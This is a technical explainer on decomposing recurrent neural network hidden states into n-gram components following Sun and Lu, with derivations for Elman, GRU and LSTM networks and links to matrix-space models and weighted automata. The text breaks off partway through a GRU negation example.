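# Reading RNN hidden states as weighted sums of n-gram components

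## Recurrent networks, n-grams and faithful explanation

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. When the sequence is a text, this vector is a running record of the words so far, and the network uses it to make predictions. Recurrent networks were the usual neural models of text in the mid-2010s. Transformers, which process all positions of a text in parallel, have since replaced them in most language work. Researchers are still studying what the vector holds. Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, showed that it is approximately a sum of smaller vectors, one for each run of consecutive words that ends at the current word. To judge that result, readers need the equations of the networks, a little calculus, and an account of what an explanation of a network should achieve.

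### The hidden state and its update

A token is the unit of text a network reads, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The network has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a table that maps each one to an embedding, a vector of learned numbers. Below, $x_t$ stands for the token at position $t$ and, in equations, for its embedding.

The hidden state $h_t$ is the vector the network holds after reading token $t$. It starts at zero, and one function $f$, with the same weights at every position, produces each new state from the current token and the previous state:

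$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

The simplest version goes back to Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, who gave a network a set of "context units" that hold a copy of the hidden units from the step before. Elman's units took values between 0 and 1, and the context units started at 0.5. Present-day versions use the hyperbolic tangent, which gives values between −1 and 1, and start from zero. The zero start matters for Sun and Lu's result, because they approximate the update around an all-zero state. The Elman update is

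$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1}).$$

The matrix $W$ acts on the token and the matrix $U$ on the previous state; training sets the entries of both. Practical networks also add a constant vector, the bias, inside the tanh. Sun and Lu omit it to keep the formulas short, and the equations below also omit it.

An Elman network overwrites its whole state at every step, which makes it hard to retain information for long. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, give the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full." To predict "were", a network must use the plural "flights", five words earlier, even though the singular "airline" is closer. Such dependencies are also hard to learn, because the error signal has to travel backwards through the same steps, and repeated multiplication tends to shrink it towards zero.

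Gates are the standard remedy. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that scales another vector entry by entry, an operation written $\odot$. Its values come from the logistic sigmoid, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced, has two of them. In Sun and Lu's form:

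$$\begin{aligned} r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1}) \\ z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}) \\ n_t &= \tanh(W_n x_t + r_t \odot U_n h_{t-1}) \\ h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot n_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1} \end{aligned}$$

The reset gate $r_t$ scales how much of the previous state enters the candidate $n_t$. When $r_t$ is near 0, the candidate depends on the current token alone. The update gate $z_t$ sets the mixture of old state and candidate, and when $z_t$ is near 1, the old state passes through almost unchanged.

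The GRU equations differ between papers in two details. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write the update gate the other way round, so that a value near 1 means the old state is replaced. Cho and colleagues apply the reset gate to $h_{t-1}$ before multiplying by the matrix $U_n$, while Sun and Lu apply it after. Chung and colleagues tried both positions in preliminary experiments and found they worked equally well.

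The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is older. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997. It carries a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$, alongside the hidden state. Without biases, the equations that Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, use are

$$\begin{aligned} \tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1}) \\ i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1}) \\ f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1}) \\ o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1}) \\ c_t &= i_t \odot \tilde c_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \\ h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) \end{aligned}$$

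The input gate $i_t$ scales how much of the new content $\tilde c_t$ enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ scales how much of the old cell remains, and the output gate $o_t$ scales how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) recount in *LSTM* that the original LSTM had no forget gate and that a later paper added it so that the network could reset itself. They compared eight variants over 5,400 training runs and found that the forget gate and the tanh on the output were the most critical parts. The next step of an LSTM uses both $c_t$ and $h_t$, so any analysis of its update has to treat the two together, although only $h_t$ feeds the prediction.

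How much the gates help depends on the data. Chung and colleagues trained all three kinds of network at matched parameter counts. On one raw speech dataset, the test loss was 6.44 for the tanh network, 3.59 for the GRU and 2.70 for the LSTM (lower is better). On four music datasets, the three performed similarly.

### From the hidden state to a prediction

A readout turns the hidden state into a prediction. In the networks that matter here it is linear: a matrix $V$ multiplies the state and gives one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

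$$s = V h_t, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

In text classification, the network chooses among classes, usually using the hidden state $h_t$ after the last token. With two classes, a single weight vector $w$ is enough, and the sign of $w^\top h_t$ gives the class. In language modelling, the network predicts the next token at every position, choosing among all the tokens in the vocabulary.

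Splitting the state is attractive because the readout is linear. If $h_t = p + q$, then $w^\top h_t = w^\top p + w^\top q$, so each part has its own share of the logit. Sun and Lu use this share as a "polarity score" for an n-gram in sentiment analysis. Probabilities do not add this way. Two parts that contribute 0.5 and 1.5 give a logit of 2, or a probability of 0.88 for the positive class, but alone they would give probabilities of 0.62 and 0.82. Additivity also fails when the readout has its own hidden layer, as in the translation system for which Cho and colleagues built the GRU.

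Experiments on these questions use a small stock of datasets:

- The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) consists of sentences from film reviews, with a sentiment label on every phrase of each sentence's parse tree; SST-2 has two classes and SST-5 has five.
- IMDB consists of whole film reviews, positive or negative, up to 437 tokens long in Sun and Lu's version, against 54 for SST.
- Yelp consists of customers' reviews of restaurants and other businesses, with labels that come from the star ratings.
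- AG-news consists of news items in four topic classes.
- The Penn Treebank (PTB) is a language-modelling benchmark of newspaper text, with about 888,000 training tokens and a vocabulary of 10,000.
- WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, in a version with about 2 million training tokens (WikiText-2) and one with about 103 million (WikiText-103).

The usual score on PTB and WikiText is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next words. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 100 means an average probability of 1 in 100.

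### Counting n-grams

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. For example, "good" is a 1-gram, or unigram, "very good" is a bigram, and "not very good" is a trigram. For decades people modelled text by counting n-grams. In principle, the probability of a word after a given history is the number of times the word follows that history, divided by the number of times the history occurs. Long histories almost never recur, so an n-gram model keeps only the last $n-1$ words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, give a bigram example from queries to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "i" is $827/2533 \approx 0.33$.

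Andrey Markov used the method in 1913 to predict vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, Claude Shannon applied it to English in 1948, and in the 1970s groups at IBM and Carnegie Mellon built speech recognisers on it. It needs no training beyond counting, and anyone can look up the counts behind a word's probability.

The weakness of n-gram models is sparse data. Even among eight related words from the restaurant queries, 32 of the 64 possible bigrams never occur. Jurafsky and Martin name two problems that neural models fixed: the number of parameters grows exponentially with $n$, and a count for one phrase gives no information about another phrase that uses different words with similar meanings. Embeddings address the second problem because similar words can have similar vectors. Unlike a table of n-gram counts, however, a hidden state has no entries that anyone can look up.

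Reading the hidden state in terms of n-grams would recover some of that legibility. The relevant n-grams are those that end at the current token, one of each length. After "not very good", they are "good", "very good" and "not very good". A text of $t$ tokens therefore has $t$ such n-grams at its last position.

### Jacobians and first-order expansions

The approximation behind Sun and Lu's result replaces a curved function by a straight line near one point. Take an Elman network whose state is a single number, and suppose that for some token the update is $f(h) = \tanh(0.5 + 0.8h)$, where $h$ is the previous state. At $h = 0$ the value is $\tanh(0.5) \approx 0.462$ and the slope is $0.8\,(1 - \tanh^2(0.5)) \approx 0.629$. The first-order Taylor expansion around zero is the line through that point with that slope:

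$$f(h) \approx 0.462 + 0.629\,h.$$

For $h = 0.1$, the line gives 0.525 and the true value is 0.523. For $h = 0.9$, the line gives 1.028, which tanh can never reach, and the true value is 0.840. The remainder is the difference between the true update and the line. Here, a state nine times as large makes the remainder about eighty times as large, because its leading term grows with the square of $h$.

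When the state is a vector with $d$ entries, the slope becomes a $d \times d$ matrix, the Jacobian. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which entry $j$ of the new state changes with entry $k$ of the old one. The expansion keeps its shape:

$$f(x_t, h_{t-1}) = f(x_t, 0) + \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|_{h=0} h_{t-1} + \text{remainder}.$$

The vector $f(x_t, 0)$ and the Jacobian at zero depend on the token $x_t$ and the trained weights, but not on earlier tokens.

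### Faithfulness and plausibility

Such an analysis might give the bigram "not good" a strongly negative score. The score looks right because the phrase is negative in English, but the network may have reached its output in another way. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse here. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

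Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an invented system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon do better with the system than without it because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights have no connection with how the model works. They argue that when a judge relies on a model's prediction of reoffending, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

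They therefore advise against testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks good. They also advise against using human-provided correct answers, since a faithful explanation must cover the model's mistakes too. Models that are supposedly interpretable by design have to pass the same tests as any other, including networks built so that their state is a sum of n-gram terms.

It is less clear what a positive test would look like. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rest on three assumptions: that two models make the same predictions only if they use the same reasoning, that a model uses similar reasoning on similar inputs, and that separate parts of the input contribute independently. They do not endorse the third assumption. Negation is an obvious problem for it when the parts are single words, though giving "not good" its own term eases the problem.

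They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so somebody will always find an input on which it fails. A useful measure describes how faithful the explanation is, for which models and on which inputs. This graded approach suits an approximation whose error depends on the size of the state.

### Three questions about any split of the state

Anyone who splits a hidden state into parts should answer three questions. Do the parts add up to the state? Does each part depend only on its own n-gram? Does the network's output depend on the parts in the way the explanation claims? Readers can easily mistake a good answer to one question for an answer to another.

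A hidden state is easy to write as an exact sum of parts, one for each token. The state starts at zero, so $h_t$ equals the sum of all the changes $h_i - h_{i-1}$ up to position $t$, and one can credit each change to the token that caused it. But "good" may change the state very differently after "not" than after "very", so its part depends on the context as well as the word. Sun and Lu's parts are context-independent, meaning that each depends only on the tokens of its own n-gram, but their sum differs from the true state by whatever the remainders contribute.

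It is even possible to have both properties at once, for any recurrent network that starts from zero. Write $H(\cdot)$ for the state after the network reads the given words and nothing else. Then

$$H(\text{not very good}) = H(\text{good}) + [H(\text{very good}) - H(\text{good})] + [H(\text{not very good}) - H(\text{very good})].$$

The hidden state for "not very good" is the exact sum of three parts, one each for the unigram, the bigram and the trigram, and each part depends only on the words in its n-gram. This identity holds whatever the network has learned, so it doesn't explain how the network works. When the network reads "not very good" from the start, it never computes $H(\text{very good})$.

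The remaining question is whether the scores faithfully explain the output. The most obvious test, subtracting a part from the final state, cannot fail. Because the readout is linear, the logit falls by exactly that part's score, and the same would happen with an arbitrary vector. A test that can fail has to change something else, for instance by deleting words from the text and comparing the new output with what the scores predict, or by using a network whose inner workings are already known.

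## Unrolling the hidden state into a sum of n-gram components

Sun and Lu derive their components by applying the first-order expansion at every position in a text and substituting each result into the next. They assume only that the update $f$ is differentiable, so the same derivation applies to Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs. For an LSTM, the memory cell and the hidden state, stacked into one vector, replace $h_t$.

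### The derivation

Expanding the update around an all-zero previous state gives

$$h_t = g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + \text{remainder}, \qquad g(x) = f(x,0), \quad A(x) = \left.\frac{\partial f(x,h)}{\partial h}\right|_{h=0}.$$

The token vector $g(x)$ is the state the network reaches when it reads token $x$ from an all-zero state. The token matrix $A(x)$ describes how token $x$ transforms a small earlier state. With $d$ hidden units, $g(x)$ has $d$ entries and $A(x)$ is a $d \times d$ matrix.

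Dropping the remainder at every step leaves a simpler recurrence. Its states carry a hat, because they differ from the states of the trained network:

$$\hat h_t = g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,\hat h_{t-1}, \qquad \hat h_0 = 0.$$

The two sequences stay close when the hidden states are small, and the errors can build up over a long text. Writing out the first three steps shows the pattern:

$$\begin{aligned} \hat h_1 &= g(x_1) \\ \hat h_2 &= g(x_2) + A(x_2)\,g(x_1) \\ \hat h_3 &= g(x_3) + A(x_3)\,g(x_2) + A(x_3)A(x_2)\,g(x_1) \end{aligned}$$

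Each new token does two things. Its matrix multiplies every term already in the sum, and its vector joins the sum as a new term. After $t$ tokens the result is

$$\hat h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_{i:t}, \qquad v_{i:t} = A(x_t)A(x_{t-1})\cdots A(x_{i+1})\,g(x_i).$$

The vector $v_{i:t}$ is the n-gram component for tokens $i$ through $t$, and $\hat h_t$ is the context sum. When $i = t$, there are no matrices to multiply, so the component is $g(x_t)$.

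The matrices appear in reverse order because the states are column vectors. Each matrix acts on the vector to its right, so the last one to act is furthest to the left. The tokens still act in reading order, with $x_{i+1}$ transforming $g(x_i)$ first and $x_t$ acting last. Writing the states as row vectors gives the same product from left to right.

Sun and Lu call the hidden state a weighted combination of n-grams, where the weights are the matrix products $A(x_t)\cdots A(x_{i+1})$ rather than scalars. A scalar can only rescale or flip a vector, but a matrix can also turn it, mix its entries, or remove some directions and keep others. A large component may therefore have no effect on a prediction if it points in a direction that the readout maps to zero.

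In Sun and Lu's sentiment classifiers, the embeddings and hidden states have 300 entries each, so each token matrix $A(x)$ has 90,000. A table of these matrices for the 17,404 tokens in their SST-2 vocabulary would hold about 1.6 billion numbers. The network has far fewer free parameters because it computes each $A(x)$ from the token's embedding and weights that all tokens share. This computation differs between Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs.

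### A network with one unit

With a single hidden unit, everything is an ordinary number. Take the Elman update $h_t = \tanh(a_x + u h_{t-1})$, where $a_x$ is the input from token $x$, and set $u = 0.8$, $a_{\text{not}} = -0.5$ and $a_{\text{good}} = 1$. The token vector is then $g(x) = \tanh(a_x)$ and the token "matrix" is the slope $A(x) = u\,(1 - \tanh^2 a_x)$. Working with unrounded values:

- $g(\text{not}) = \tanh(-0.5) = -0.462$
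- $g(\text{good}) = \tanh(1) = 0.762$
- $A(\text{good}) = 0.8 \times (1 - 0.762^2) = 0.336$

After "not good", the unigram component is $g(\text{good}) = 0.762$ and the bigram component is $A(\text{good})\,g(\text{not}) = 0.336 \times (-0.462) = -0.155$. Their sum is 0.606, while the true hidden state is $\tanh(1 + 0.8 \times (-0.462)) = 0.558$.

The next word is "enough", with $a_{\text{enough}} = 0.2$, which gives $g(\text{enough}) = 0.197$ and $A(\text{enough}) = 0.769$. Adding this word multiplies both earlier components by 0.769 and creates a new one. For comparison, the last column of the table gives each n-gram's exact part in the identity based on running the network on the n-gram alone, for example $H(\text{good enough}) - H(\text{enough})$.

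| N-gram | Component | Value | Exact difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| enough | $g(\text{enough})$ | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| good enough | $A(\text{enough})\,g(\text{good})$ | 0.586 | 0.472 |
| not good enough | $A(\text{enough})A(\text{good})\,g(\text{not})$ | −0.119 | −0.100 |
| Sum | | 0.664 | 0.569 |

The exact differences add up to the true state, 0.569. The components have the right signs and the right order of size, but their sum is 0.094 too high.

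Word order matters even though the matrices here are single numbers, which can be multiplied in any order, because the first token of an n-gram enters through $g$ and the later ones through $A$. For "good not", the context sum is $g(\text{not}) + A(\text{not})\,g(\text{good}) = -0.462 + 0.479 = 0.017$, compared with 0.606 for "not good".

In this example, the interaction between words comes from the tanh. Without it, $A(x)$ would be 0.8 for every token, and every bigram that begins with "not" would have the same component. With the tanh, the component is $-0.155$ for "not good" and $-0.355$ for "not enough", because the slope of the tanh depends on the current token. In an Elman network, the curvature of the tanh makes each component depend on all the words in its n-gram, and it also produces the remainder.

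Negation needs more than one unit, because a single unit cannot reverse both "good" and "bad". Since $u$ is positive, $A(x)$ is positive for every token, so any bigram that begins with "not" has a negative component. That is correct for "not good". But if "bad" has $a_{\text{bad}} = -1$, then $g(\text{bad}) = -0.762$ and the context sum for "not bad" is $-0.917$, which makes "not bad" more negative than "bad". To reverse both adjectives, the matrix for "good" must send $g(\text{not})$ towards the negative side of the readout, and the matrix for "bad" must send it towards the positive side.

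### What a component means

After "the film was not good", the sum has five components, one for each n-gram that ends at "good", and none for "film was". Those two words affect the state only through longer n-grams, after the matrices of "not" and "good" have transformed their contribution. If the next word is "but", the component for "not good but" replaces the one for "not good".

The component for "not good" is $A(\text{good})\,g(\text{not})$, the vector of "not" as transformed by "good". The vector of "good" is a separate term. The network's representation of the whole phrase is closer to the sum of these two terms than to the bigram component alone. In the one-unit example, the bigram component is negative while the state after "not good" is positive. The component approximates how the state changes when "not" comes before "good", and the exact change is $0.558 - 0.762 = -0.203$.

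No single component measures the importance of a word. The token at position $k$ supplies the vector in one component and a matrix in each of the $k-1$ components that start earlier, so deleting it alters all of them. Removing "good" from "not good enough" lowers the context sum from 0.664 to $-0.158$, a drop of about 0.82. The component that starts at "good" accounts for only 0.59 of this. The rest comes from "not", whose vector is no longer multiplied by the small factor $A(\text{good})$.

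Every component is also built from single-token parts. The component for "not bad" is computed from $g(\text{not})$ and $A(\text{bad})$, and the phrase has no parameters of its own. In a table of n-gram counts, each phrase has a separate entry that can take any value independently of the others. The formula has an advantage over sparse counts because it gives a vector even to phrases that never occurred in training. But since every string of tokens has a component, finding one for a phrase is not evidence that the network learned anything about that phrase.

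The terms of this sum can also be read as contributions of single tokens. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) gives the same sum for a network whose update has no nonlinearity, where it holds exactly. The paper calls each term the contribution of the token at one earlier step, and adds up the contributions of all the letters in a word. Both names are reasonable, because each term starts from the vector of one token but its value depends on every token from there to the present. The paper also notes that with a nonlinear update, the contribution of a sequence depends on the hidden state at the start of that sequence. Sun and Lu's components avoid this dependence only because the expansion fixes the earlier state at zero, so they describe the effect of an n-gram when the network reaches it with a small state.

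### The algebraic argument

Sun and Lu also reach matrix products from another direction, by asking how one ought to represent n-grams in the first place. Let $p$, $q$ and $s$ be the representations of any three n-grams, and let $\otimes$ be the operation that combines two representations. They set two conditions:

- Associativity: $(p \otimes q) \otimes s = p \otimes (q \otimes s)$. It should not matter whether one builds "not very good" from "not very" and "good" or from "not" and "very good".
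- Identity: combining an n-gram with the empty string leaves its representation unchanged.

A set with an operation that meets both conditions is a monoid. Strings form a monoid under concatenation, and $d \times d$ matrices form one under multiplication, with the identity matrix in the role of the empty string. So one can give each token a matrix $A_x$ and represent an n-gram by the product of its tokens' matrices. Sun and Lu put each new matrix on the left, by analogy with a reader whose understanding of a phrase changes as each word arrives. To get a vector, they apply the product to a fixed vector $\mathbf{u}$:

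$$A_{x_t} A_{x_{t-1}} \cdots A_{x_i}\,\mathbf{u}.$$

This has the form of $v_{i:t}$, with $A_{x_i}\mathbf{u}$ in place of $g(x_i)$. The RNN version is more general, since in most cases no single $\mathbf{u}$ satisfies $A_x\mathbf{u} = g(x)$ for every token $x$.

The two conditions are weak. Vectors under addition satisfy them, and so does any other way of adding up a bag of words. Sun and Lu remark that order should matter too, which rules out addition but not the trained network itself. Each token $x$ defines a function from states to states, $h \mapsto f(x,h)$, and function composition is associative, with the function that leaves every state unchanged as its identity. The full nonlinear network therefore satisfies both conditions exactly, so the argument gives no reason to prefer its linear part.

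Associativity is also questionable as a claim about meaning. The meaning of "old men and women" depends on whether "old" applies to the men alone or to both. Rudolph and Giesbrecht (2010) proposed representing words by matrices on similar grounds in *Compositional Matrix-Space Models of Language*. They call associativity "somewhat acceptable" because language arrives as a stream, but put more weight on the fact that matrix multiplication is sensitive to word order.

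The monoid argument yields a product for each n-gram but no sum over n-grams, so Sun and Lu justify the sum separately. They argue that the component for the whole text, $v_{1:t}$, is a transformed version of the first word's vector, whereas a network predicting the next word should draw on all the earlier words. Adding the components gives each word its own term. They note that earlier language models and word-embedding methods also combined the surrounding words in a weighted sum.

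It is therefore reasonable to look for this form in trained networks. But the algebra also holds for a network with random weights, so experiments are needed to tell whether trained networks rely on it.

### Earlier models with words as matrices

Several researchers had modeled word composition with matrices before anyone found matrix products inside recurrent networks. Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, represent a noun by a vector of corpus statistics and an adjective by a matrix. They compute the vector for "red car" by multiplying the matrix of "red" by the vector of "car". Treating an adjective as a function lets its effect vary with the noun. For example, a red Ferrari is red on the outside, while a red watermelon is red on the inside. They collected vectors for 26,440 adjective-noun pairs from a corpus of 2.83 billion tokens and fitted a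 separate matrix for each of 36 adjectives by regression. The fitted matrices predicted the vectors of held-out pairs better than adding or multiplying the two words' vectors did.

In this model the earlier word transforms the later one, as an English adjective modifies the noun after it, but in a recurrent network the later word transforms the earlier one. The network's component for "red car" is $A(\text{car})\,g(\text{red})$. In its component for "not good", "good" operates on "not", although a linguist would expect "not" to be the operator. This order is unavoidable because the network has already turned "not" into a state when it processes "good".

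Rudolph and Giesbrecht represent every word as a matrix, whatever kind of word it is. They justify this by treating a person's mental state as a vector and each word the person hears as a function that changes it, much as a recurrent network updates its hidden state. By adding one extra row and column to each matrix, they reproduce vector addition, so a bag-of-words model is a special case of theirs. They think some effects, such as settling the meaning of an ambiguous word after the fact, are beyond any linear map, and they suggest putting simple nonlinear functions between the matrices. A recurrent network has such functions, but the first-order expansion replaces them with linear approximations. If Rudolph and Giesbrecht are right, a network's handling of late disambiguation should be found in the remainder of the expansion.

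Their paper has no method for learning the matrices. Yessenalina and Cardie (2011), in *Compositional Matrix-Space Models for Sentiment Analysis*, supplied one. They gave each word a matrix of the form

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} A & b \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

and scored a phrase by multiplying its matrices in text order, with a fixed vector at each end. The matrices were only $3 \times 3$, and sizes up to 50 did no better. They trained on phrases from news articles, 8,022 in all, with labels from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive).

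The learned scores show that products of small matrices can capture negation and emphasis. Only the ranking of the scores matters here, not their signs:

| Adjective | Model | Alone | After "very" | After "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | Matrix model | 2.81 | 3.53 | −0.16 |
| good | Bag of words | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.09 |
| bad | Matrix model | −1.67 | −2.01 | −0.54 |
| bad | Bag of words | −1.42 | −1.38 | −1.85 |

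The matrix model moves "not good" below "good" and "not bad" above "bad". The bag of words has one weight per word, so "not" must move both in the same direction, as in the one-unit network. But the matrices were hard to train, so a model that can express negation may still fail to learn it. Yessenalina and Cardie got an average error of 0.64 points when they started from the bag-of-words solution and 0.74 when they started from random matrices, which was worse than the 0.67 of the bag of words.

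Sun and Lu list this model as purely multiplicative, in contrast to their own form, which multiplies and adds. The difference is smaller than their list suggests. Multiplying two of Yessenalina and Cardie's matrices gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} A_1 & b_1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} A_2 & b_2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} A_1A_2 & b_1 + A_1b_2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A third word adds the term $A_1A_2b_3$ to the upper right corner. The product therefore contains a sum with one term for each n-gram that begins at the first word, whereas Sun and Lu's n-grams all end at the last word.

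Giving every word a separate matrix requires many parameters if the matrices are large. *Modeling Compositionality with Multiplicative Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) avoids this by making each word's matrix a weighted sum of a few shared base matrices, with the word's embedding as the weights. If the embeddings are one-hot, each word selects its own base matrix, and the model again has a separate matrix per word. The token matrices in a trained recurrent network are also functions of the embedding, although nobody designed them as word representations.

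### The context sum as a weighted automaton

The bordered matrix works for recurrent networks too. Add a constant 1 to the end of the state, and the recurrence for the context sum becomes a single multiplication:

$$\begin{bmatrix} \hat h_t \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = M(x_t)\begin{bmatrix} \hat h_{t-1} \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M(x) = \begin{bmatrix} A(x) & g(x) \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

In the one-unit example,

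$$M(\text{good})\,M(\text{not}) = \begin{bmatrix} 0.336 & 0.762 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 0.629 & -0.462 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.211 & 0.606 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The upper right entry is the context sum for "not good". The upper left entry is the factor by which the whole phrase would scale an earlier state. Matrices of this kind also form a monoid. This monoid produces the sum as well as the products, so it fits the recurrent network better than the one in Sun and Lu's argument.

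A model that multiplies one matrix per symbol is a weighted finite automaton. Such an automaton has a finite set of states and, for each symbol, a weight on every transition from one state to another. As Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Recurrences*, set out, the score of a path is the product of its weights, including weights for where it starts and ends, and the score of a string is the sum over all paths that read it. (They also allow operations other than ordinary addition and multiplication.)

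For the context sum, the automaton has $d+1$ states: a start state and one state for each hidden unit. On reading token $x$, it has these transitions:

- from the start state back to itself, with weight 1;
- from the start state to unit $k$, with weight $g_k(x)$, the $k$-th entry of the token vector;
- from unit $j$ to unit $k$, with weight $A_{kj}(x)$.

A path can stay in the start state for any number of steps, but it cannot return after leaving. The n-gram component $v_{i:t}$ collects all the paths that leave at token $i$, the n-gram's first token, and its entry $k$ is the sum of the scores of those that end in unit $k$. In the one-unit network, "not good" has two paths. One leaves at "not" and has a score of $-0.462 \times 0.336 = -0.155$, and the other leaves at "good" and has a score of 0.762.

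Peng and colleagues call a recurrence rational if a weighted automaton can compute each entry of its hidden state. They show that the affine update $h_t = A(x_t)h_{t-1} + g(x_t)$ is rational, using one automaton per entry. These automata differ only in the state where paths must end. In *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018) study linear second-order networks, whose update multiplies the input by the previous state. They prove that when the inputs are discrete symbols, every weighted automaton with $n$ states is equivalent to such a network with $n$ hidden units, and vice versa. Sun and Lu's simplified network with $d$ units is therefore equivalent to a weighted automaton with $d+1$ states.

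This limits what the context sum can compute. Any function on strings has an infinite table, called the Hankel matrix, with a row for every possible beginning, a column for every possible ending, and the function's value on the joined string in each cell. Rabusseau and colleagues use a theorem that the rank of this matrix equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton for the function. Any score that a linear readout takes from the context sum has a Hankel matrix of rank at most $d+1$. If a trained network computes a function of higher rank, the difference has to come from the remainder.

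Peng and colleagues conjectured that Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs all go beyond weighted automata, because their updates apply a nonlinear function to the previous state. Later work on saturated networks only partly supported this. Saturation is an idealisation in which the weights grow without limit until every gate and tanh takes an extreme value. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) recounts a proof that saturated LSTMs are not rational, using a function whose Hankel matrix has infinite rank. Saturated Elman networks and GRUs are rational, because they are equivalent to finite-state machines, although the automaton may need a very large number of states. This automaton differs from the one made from $g$ and $A$, because saturation drives the hidden units to the ends of their range, while Sun and Lu's expansion needs them near zero.

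## The components in Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs

For each architecture, the token vector $g(x)$ is the update at a zero previous state, and the token matrix $A(x)$ is the update's Jacobian with respect to that state, also evaluated at zero. The derivatives of the two nonlinear functions are $\tanh'(a) = 1 - \tanh^2(a)$ and $\sigma'(a) = \sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$. If the network has biases, $Wx$ becomes $Wx + b$ in the formulas below, except in one common version of the GRU.

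### Elman networks

Write $\mathrm{diag}[v]$ for the diagonal matrix with the entries of $v$ on its diagonal. Multiplying a matrix by it from the left scales row $j$ by $v_j$. For the Elman update $\tanh(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1})$,

$$g(x) = \tanh(Wx), \qquad A(x) = \mathrm{diag}\left[1 - \tanh^2(Wx)\right] U.$$

All tokens share the matrix $U$. Row $j$ of $U$ contains the weights from the previous state to unit $j$, and the token scales that row by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is near 1 if the token alone leaves unit $j$ near 0, but falls to 0.19 if the token alone drives the unit to 0.9. A token that pushes a unit far from 0 therefore also blocks most of what the unit would have received from earlier tokens.

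This form is restrictive. The factors are never negative, so each entry of $A(x)$ has the same sign for every token. The factors also equal $1 - g_j(x)^2$, so two tokens with opposite token vectors have the same token matrix. If "good" and "bad" were exact opposites, $A(\text{good})\,g(\text{not})$ and $A(\text{bad})\,g(\text{not})$ would be the same vector, and "not" would shift both adjectives' vectors in the same direction. An Elman network can avoid this only if $g_j(\text{good})$ and $g_j(\text{bad})$ differ in magnitude for some unit $j$.

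### GRUs

With the previous state at zero, the gates and the candidate of a GRU depend on the token alone:

$$r(x) = \sigma(W_r x), \qquad z(x) = \sigma(W_z x), \qquad n(x) = \tanh(W_n x).$$

The token vector is $g(x) = (1 - z(x)) \odot n(x)$, the part of the candidate that the update gate lets in. Differentiating $(1-z_t)\odot n_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}$ by the product rule gives a token matrix with three terms (omitting the argument $x$ on the right):

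$$A(x) = \underbrace{\mathrm{diag}\left[(1-z)\odot(1-n^2)\odot r\right]U_n}_{\text{candidate}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathrm{diag}\left[n\odot z\odot(1-z)\right]U_z}_{\text{update gate}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{diag}[z]}_{\text{copying}}.$$

The candidate term resembles the Elman matrix. It multiplies the earlier state by $U_n$, with each row scaled by three factors that depend on the token: the slope of the tanh, the reset gate, and the share of the candidate that enters the state.

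The copying term is the update gate itself. It carries each unit's old value forward without mixing it with other units.

The update-gate term is there because the earlier state also influences the gate. If the earlier state raises the gate in some unit, less of the new candidate enters, and the loss is proportional to the candidate $n(x)$. The sign of this term therefore depends on the token, which is impossible in an Elman network. It gives a simple way to represent negation. Take a GRU with one unit, and let $U_n = 0$ and $U_z = 5$. Let every token set the update gate to 0.5, with candidates of 0.8 for "good", −0.8 for "bad" and 0.2 for "not". Then:

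- $g(\text{not}) = 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$
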